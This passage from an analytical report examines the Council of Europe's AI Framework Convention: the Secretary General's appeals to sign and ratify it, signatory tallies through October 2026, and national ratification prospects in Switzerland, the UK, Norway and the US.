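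The four governments that wanted flexibility on companies have all signed, so the compromise achieved its immediate aim. Its value depends on whether they ratify, and Hoxtell considers US ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The critics' case would be strongest if the United States never joined and the text it had insisted on weakening stayed weak.

Stoyanova argues that the convention's general wording need not make its duties weak, because it requires states to keep AI consistent with human rights law, and its principles can guide courts as they develop that law. This argument is more convincing for Europe than for the rest of the world. A claimant in a Council of Europe country can eventually take her government to the European Court of Human Rights, which may draw on the convention when it interprets her existing rights. If she lives in one of the 27 EU countries, she also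 has the AI Act. A claimant in Uruguay has neither the court nor the Act, so much more depends on the convention's wording and how her government applies it.

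## From signature to ratification

Berge's requests to governments changed as the treaty advanced. In Kyoto in October 2023, he asked them to join the talks and sign later. His next known speech on the convention was in Strasbourg on 9 April 2025, seven months after it had opened for signature. He asked for ratification in that speech. In Seoul and London that December, he asked states to sign and ratify.

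By 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it. It was therefore not legally binding on anyone when Berge left office at the end of August.

### The appeal to parliamentarians

Armenia hosted the Strasbourg event during a session of the Parliamentary Assembly. The event's theme was legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to know the law and rely on it. In *Legal certainty and trust in AI*, Berge illustrated the theme with the case of the Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer serving 21 years in prison. The man filed a complaint, Berge said, "but the damage was done".

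The story is memorable but doesn't support the case for ratification well. The man was already able to complain, and a complaint comes too late to stop a chatbot from producing a falsehood. The convention could help prevent the falsehood, but how much would depend on the measures each party chose for private companies. Berge gives a better example, in which a migrant seeking public services meets a chatbot that does not recognise his name or understand his accent. Parties must apply the treaty in full to public services, so his government would have a clear duty to deal with the problem.

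Berge then made a "special request" to everyone present: "Help move the ratification process forward." The Council of Europe's news item, *Parliamentarians can promote responsible AI governance* (2025), had a more urgent line in its headline, that the convention should enter into force "quickly". That line is not in the text of the speech, which the organisation labelled "as delivered".

Immediately after the request, Berge mentioned keen interest in the convention outside Europe. He said that every country, "especially those in the Global South", deserved a real voice in shaping the future of technology. He did not explain how ratification would provide one, but most countries in the Global South cannot apply to join the convention until enough existing signatories have ratified it.

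Parliamentarians were the right people to ask, because a government can usually sign a treaty on its own but needs parliament's approval to ratify it. The Assembly's members also sit in their national parliaments, so Berge could address legislators from many countries at once. Norway's procedure is typical. In April 2026 its government asked the Storting, the Norwegian parliament, for consent to ratify a different treaty, which sets up a claims commission for Ukraine (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Proposition to the Storting on Norwegian participation in Claims Commission*, 2026).

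The Norwegian example also shows the limits of the appeal, because members of the Storting cannot approve a treaty until the government puts it before them. Members of parliament can press ministers to act, as several have done in Britain.

### Ukraine's signature and the London speech

On 15 May 2025, five weeks after the Strasbourg speech, Berge represented the Council of Europe when Ukraine signed the convention. The ceremony took place in Strasbourg at EuroDIG, a yearly European meeting on internet policy. Oleksandr Bornyakov, a deputy minister of digital transformation, signed for Ukraine, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukraine has signed an international convention on AI* (2025).

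Bornyakov linked the treaty to Ukraine's plans to soon build AI into Diia, its app for government services, and Mriya, its platform for schools. He wanted a foundation for using the technology safely. His ministry also planned to introduce HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's risk assessment method, to help companies check their products. Ukraine can do all this before its parliament approves the treaty.

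Berge addressed a larger parliamentary audience at Westminster on 15 December 2025, at a conference on AI that the Assembly had organised with the British parliament. Much of the speech concerned elections. Berge said AI had changed how citizens form opinions and had given foreign governments and groups more ways to manipulate them. As in Seoul, he cited the deepfakes aimed at Moldova's president, adding that women were too often the victims of such attacks. He also said automated systems should assist elected representatives and never replace them.

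The Moldovan example shows that a signature alone has little effect. Moldova had signed the treaty on the first day, but the treaty was not in force during the election and did not oblige any state to act against the deepfakes. Berge ended his account of the treaty by encouraging all member states, and countries outside Europe, to "sign and ratify".

### Checking the figures

Berge's totals were accurate, including the figure of 15 signatories in April 2025. The total he gave in London, seventeen nations and the EU, included Bosnia and Herzegovina, which had become the 18th signatory only six days earlier, according to CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe’s AI Framework Convention* (2025).

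Berge mistakenly said in London that the signatories included four non-member states. There were five: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

The Dutch government keeps a public record of the Council of Europe convention, with the date of each signature. On 23 October 2026 it listed 20 states and the EU:

| Year | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States, EU | 11 |
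| 2025 | Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine, Uruguay, Bosnia and Herzegovina | 18 |
| 2026, to 23 October | Armenia, North Macedonia, Albania | 21 |

All three signatures of 2026 came from member states. No country outside Europe has signed since Uruguay in September 2025.

Some websites wrongly state that the treaty is already in force. An August 2025 update to Werner's (2024) article *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* gave 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified the treaty. None of the three had ratified it, and France has not signed it.

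### Where the missing ratifications could come from

The convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Even if all four had arrived in December 2026, the waiting period would have delayed entry into force until 1 April 2027.

The EU's decision to join alone makes the requirement for three Council of Europe member states harder to meet. None of the 27 EU countries has signed separately, because the EU claims the exclusive power to conclude the treaty. The Council of the European Union expects to let them join only if the EU fails to get the 27 votes it wants in the Conference of the Parties. The Conference will settle its voting rules only after the treaty enters into force.

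Of the 19 Council of Europe member states outside the EU, fifteen have signed, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. Few European states are left to answer Berge's call for more signatures, and the treaty's entry into force now depends mainly on whether at least three of those fifteen ratify it.

On 15 May 2026, the day the EU ratified the AI convention, four other signatories ratified different treaties, according to the Council of Europe's list of changes for that month. Armenia ratified a convention on the manipulation of sports competitions, Liechtenstein a protocol on terrorism, Moldova a protocol updating the data protection treaty, and Ukraine the convention on the claims commission. If all four had also ratified the AI convention, it would have entered into force on 1 September 2026.

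Those other treaties suggest that the pace of ratification can vary widely. The treaties that Armenia, Liechtenstein and Moldova ratified had been open for signature for more than seven years. Ukraine ratified the claims convention about five months after it opened, because the treaty concerns compensation for the war on Ukrainian territory. The AI convention offers no government such a direct benefit, and it is not unusual for a treaty of this kind to go two years without any state ratifying it.

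### Switzerland and the United Kingdom

Switzerland has made the clearest commitment. Its government, the Federal Council, decided on 12 February 2025 to ratify the convention and write it into Swiss law, and signed six weeks later. Officials are drafting an act with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The government also plans non-binding measures. In February 2026, its advisory board on digital policy discussed voluntary commitments by industries, codes of ethics and technical standards, according to the government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026).

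The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence* gave the end of 2026 as the target for putting a bill out to public consultation, but by 28 October 2026 the date had moved to spring 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, OFCOM. Parliament must then approve ratification, as Mondaq's *Switzerland outlines regulatory approach to artificial intelligence* explains, so Switzerland is unlikely to ratify in 2027. However, Switzerland is using the time to decide which laws to change before it takes on the treaty's duties, so its ratification should bring real changes for people there.

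The British government supports the treaty but has given no date for ratification. On 3 February 2026, seven weeks after Berge's speech at Westminster, Lord Clement-Jones asked in the House of Lords when the United Kingdom would ratify. The minister, Lord Leong, described Britain's work with international bodies in general terms and did not answer the question (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

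Three weeks later, a parliamentary committee got a fuller answer from Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. He saw "no significant obstacles", because the convention largely relies on human rights protections that countries already have. He said the delay came from the amount of work needed for such a broad treaty. Sir Desmond Swayne, a committee member, asked how Britain would meet the duty to address risks from private companies. Narayan said the government was still working out how to fit the treaty to its existing approach, in which separate regulators oversee separate sectors. Whether this would mean extending the rules for companies was "still an open question", according to the uncorrected transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

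Britain was among the countries that had wanted the freedom to choose how to treat companies, but Narayan's answer shows that some 18 months after signing, it had not decided how to use that freedom. The compromise's loose wording made the treaty easier to sign but postponed a difficult choice.

On 23 June 2026, a peer again asked for a ratification date. The peer also asked how "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" once Britain ratified, as the government had previously stated. The minister gave no date. She replied that the convention was flexible, created no new human rights obligations and suited regulation by sector, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

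The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which questioned Narayan, has kept pressing the government. In September it called for a new AI law and a single regulator, and said Britain should seek to join international agreements on AI safety. Its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), did not name the convention. The government missed the deadline to respond and made no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

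### Norway, Japan, Canada and the United States

On the day it signed, Norway, Berge's country, decided how it would treat private companies, a choice Britain was still considering in 2026. But Norway had not ratified by 23 October 2026, and its government is not known to have asked the Storting for consent.

Japan and Canada, which signed just before a Council of Europe event on African engagement in AI governance, had not ratified by then either. Four ratifications were missing, and three of them had to come from member states, so Japan or Canada could supply only the remaining one.

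The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden. In October 2026 it was still listed as a signatory but had not ratified. Ratification normally requires the support of two thirds of the Senate, which is difficult to get under any president, and Hoxtell's view that the Trump administration is highly unlikely to pursue it remains plausible. The treaty can enter into force without the United States, but US absence would matter more for Berge's claim to global reach, because many of the leading AI companies are American.

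### Did Berge's appeals make a difference?

The timing of signatures cannot show what Berge's speeches caused. Ukraine signed five weeks after his Strasbourg appeal, but it had taken part in the negotiations and would have needed time to prepare. Armenia, which hosted that event, signed nine months later, but it may have been interested in the treaty before it invited him.

The overall pace of signing also does not show whether the Strasbourg speech had an effect. Fifteen signatures came in the seven months before it and only six in the eighteen months after, but this slowdown could have happened whatever the speech's effect, because the most willing governments tend to sign first and few eligible member states remained. The EU had already made clear when it signed in 2024 that it meant to conclude the treaty later, so its ratification was under way in principle before Berge called for ratifications.

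Berge was also one of several people making the same request. Mario Hernández Ramos, who chaired the Council of Europe's AI committee, spoke at the London conference about parliaments' role in promoting ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *CAI Chair Participates in Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence in London* (2025). When the British committee questioned Narayan, its chair said members had been exploring the convention on a visit to Strasbourg and in later talks with members of the Council of Europe. This contact may well have helped put ratification on the committee's agenda, but there is no evidence that Berge's speeches did so, and no government is known to have credited him with its decision to sign.
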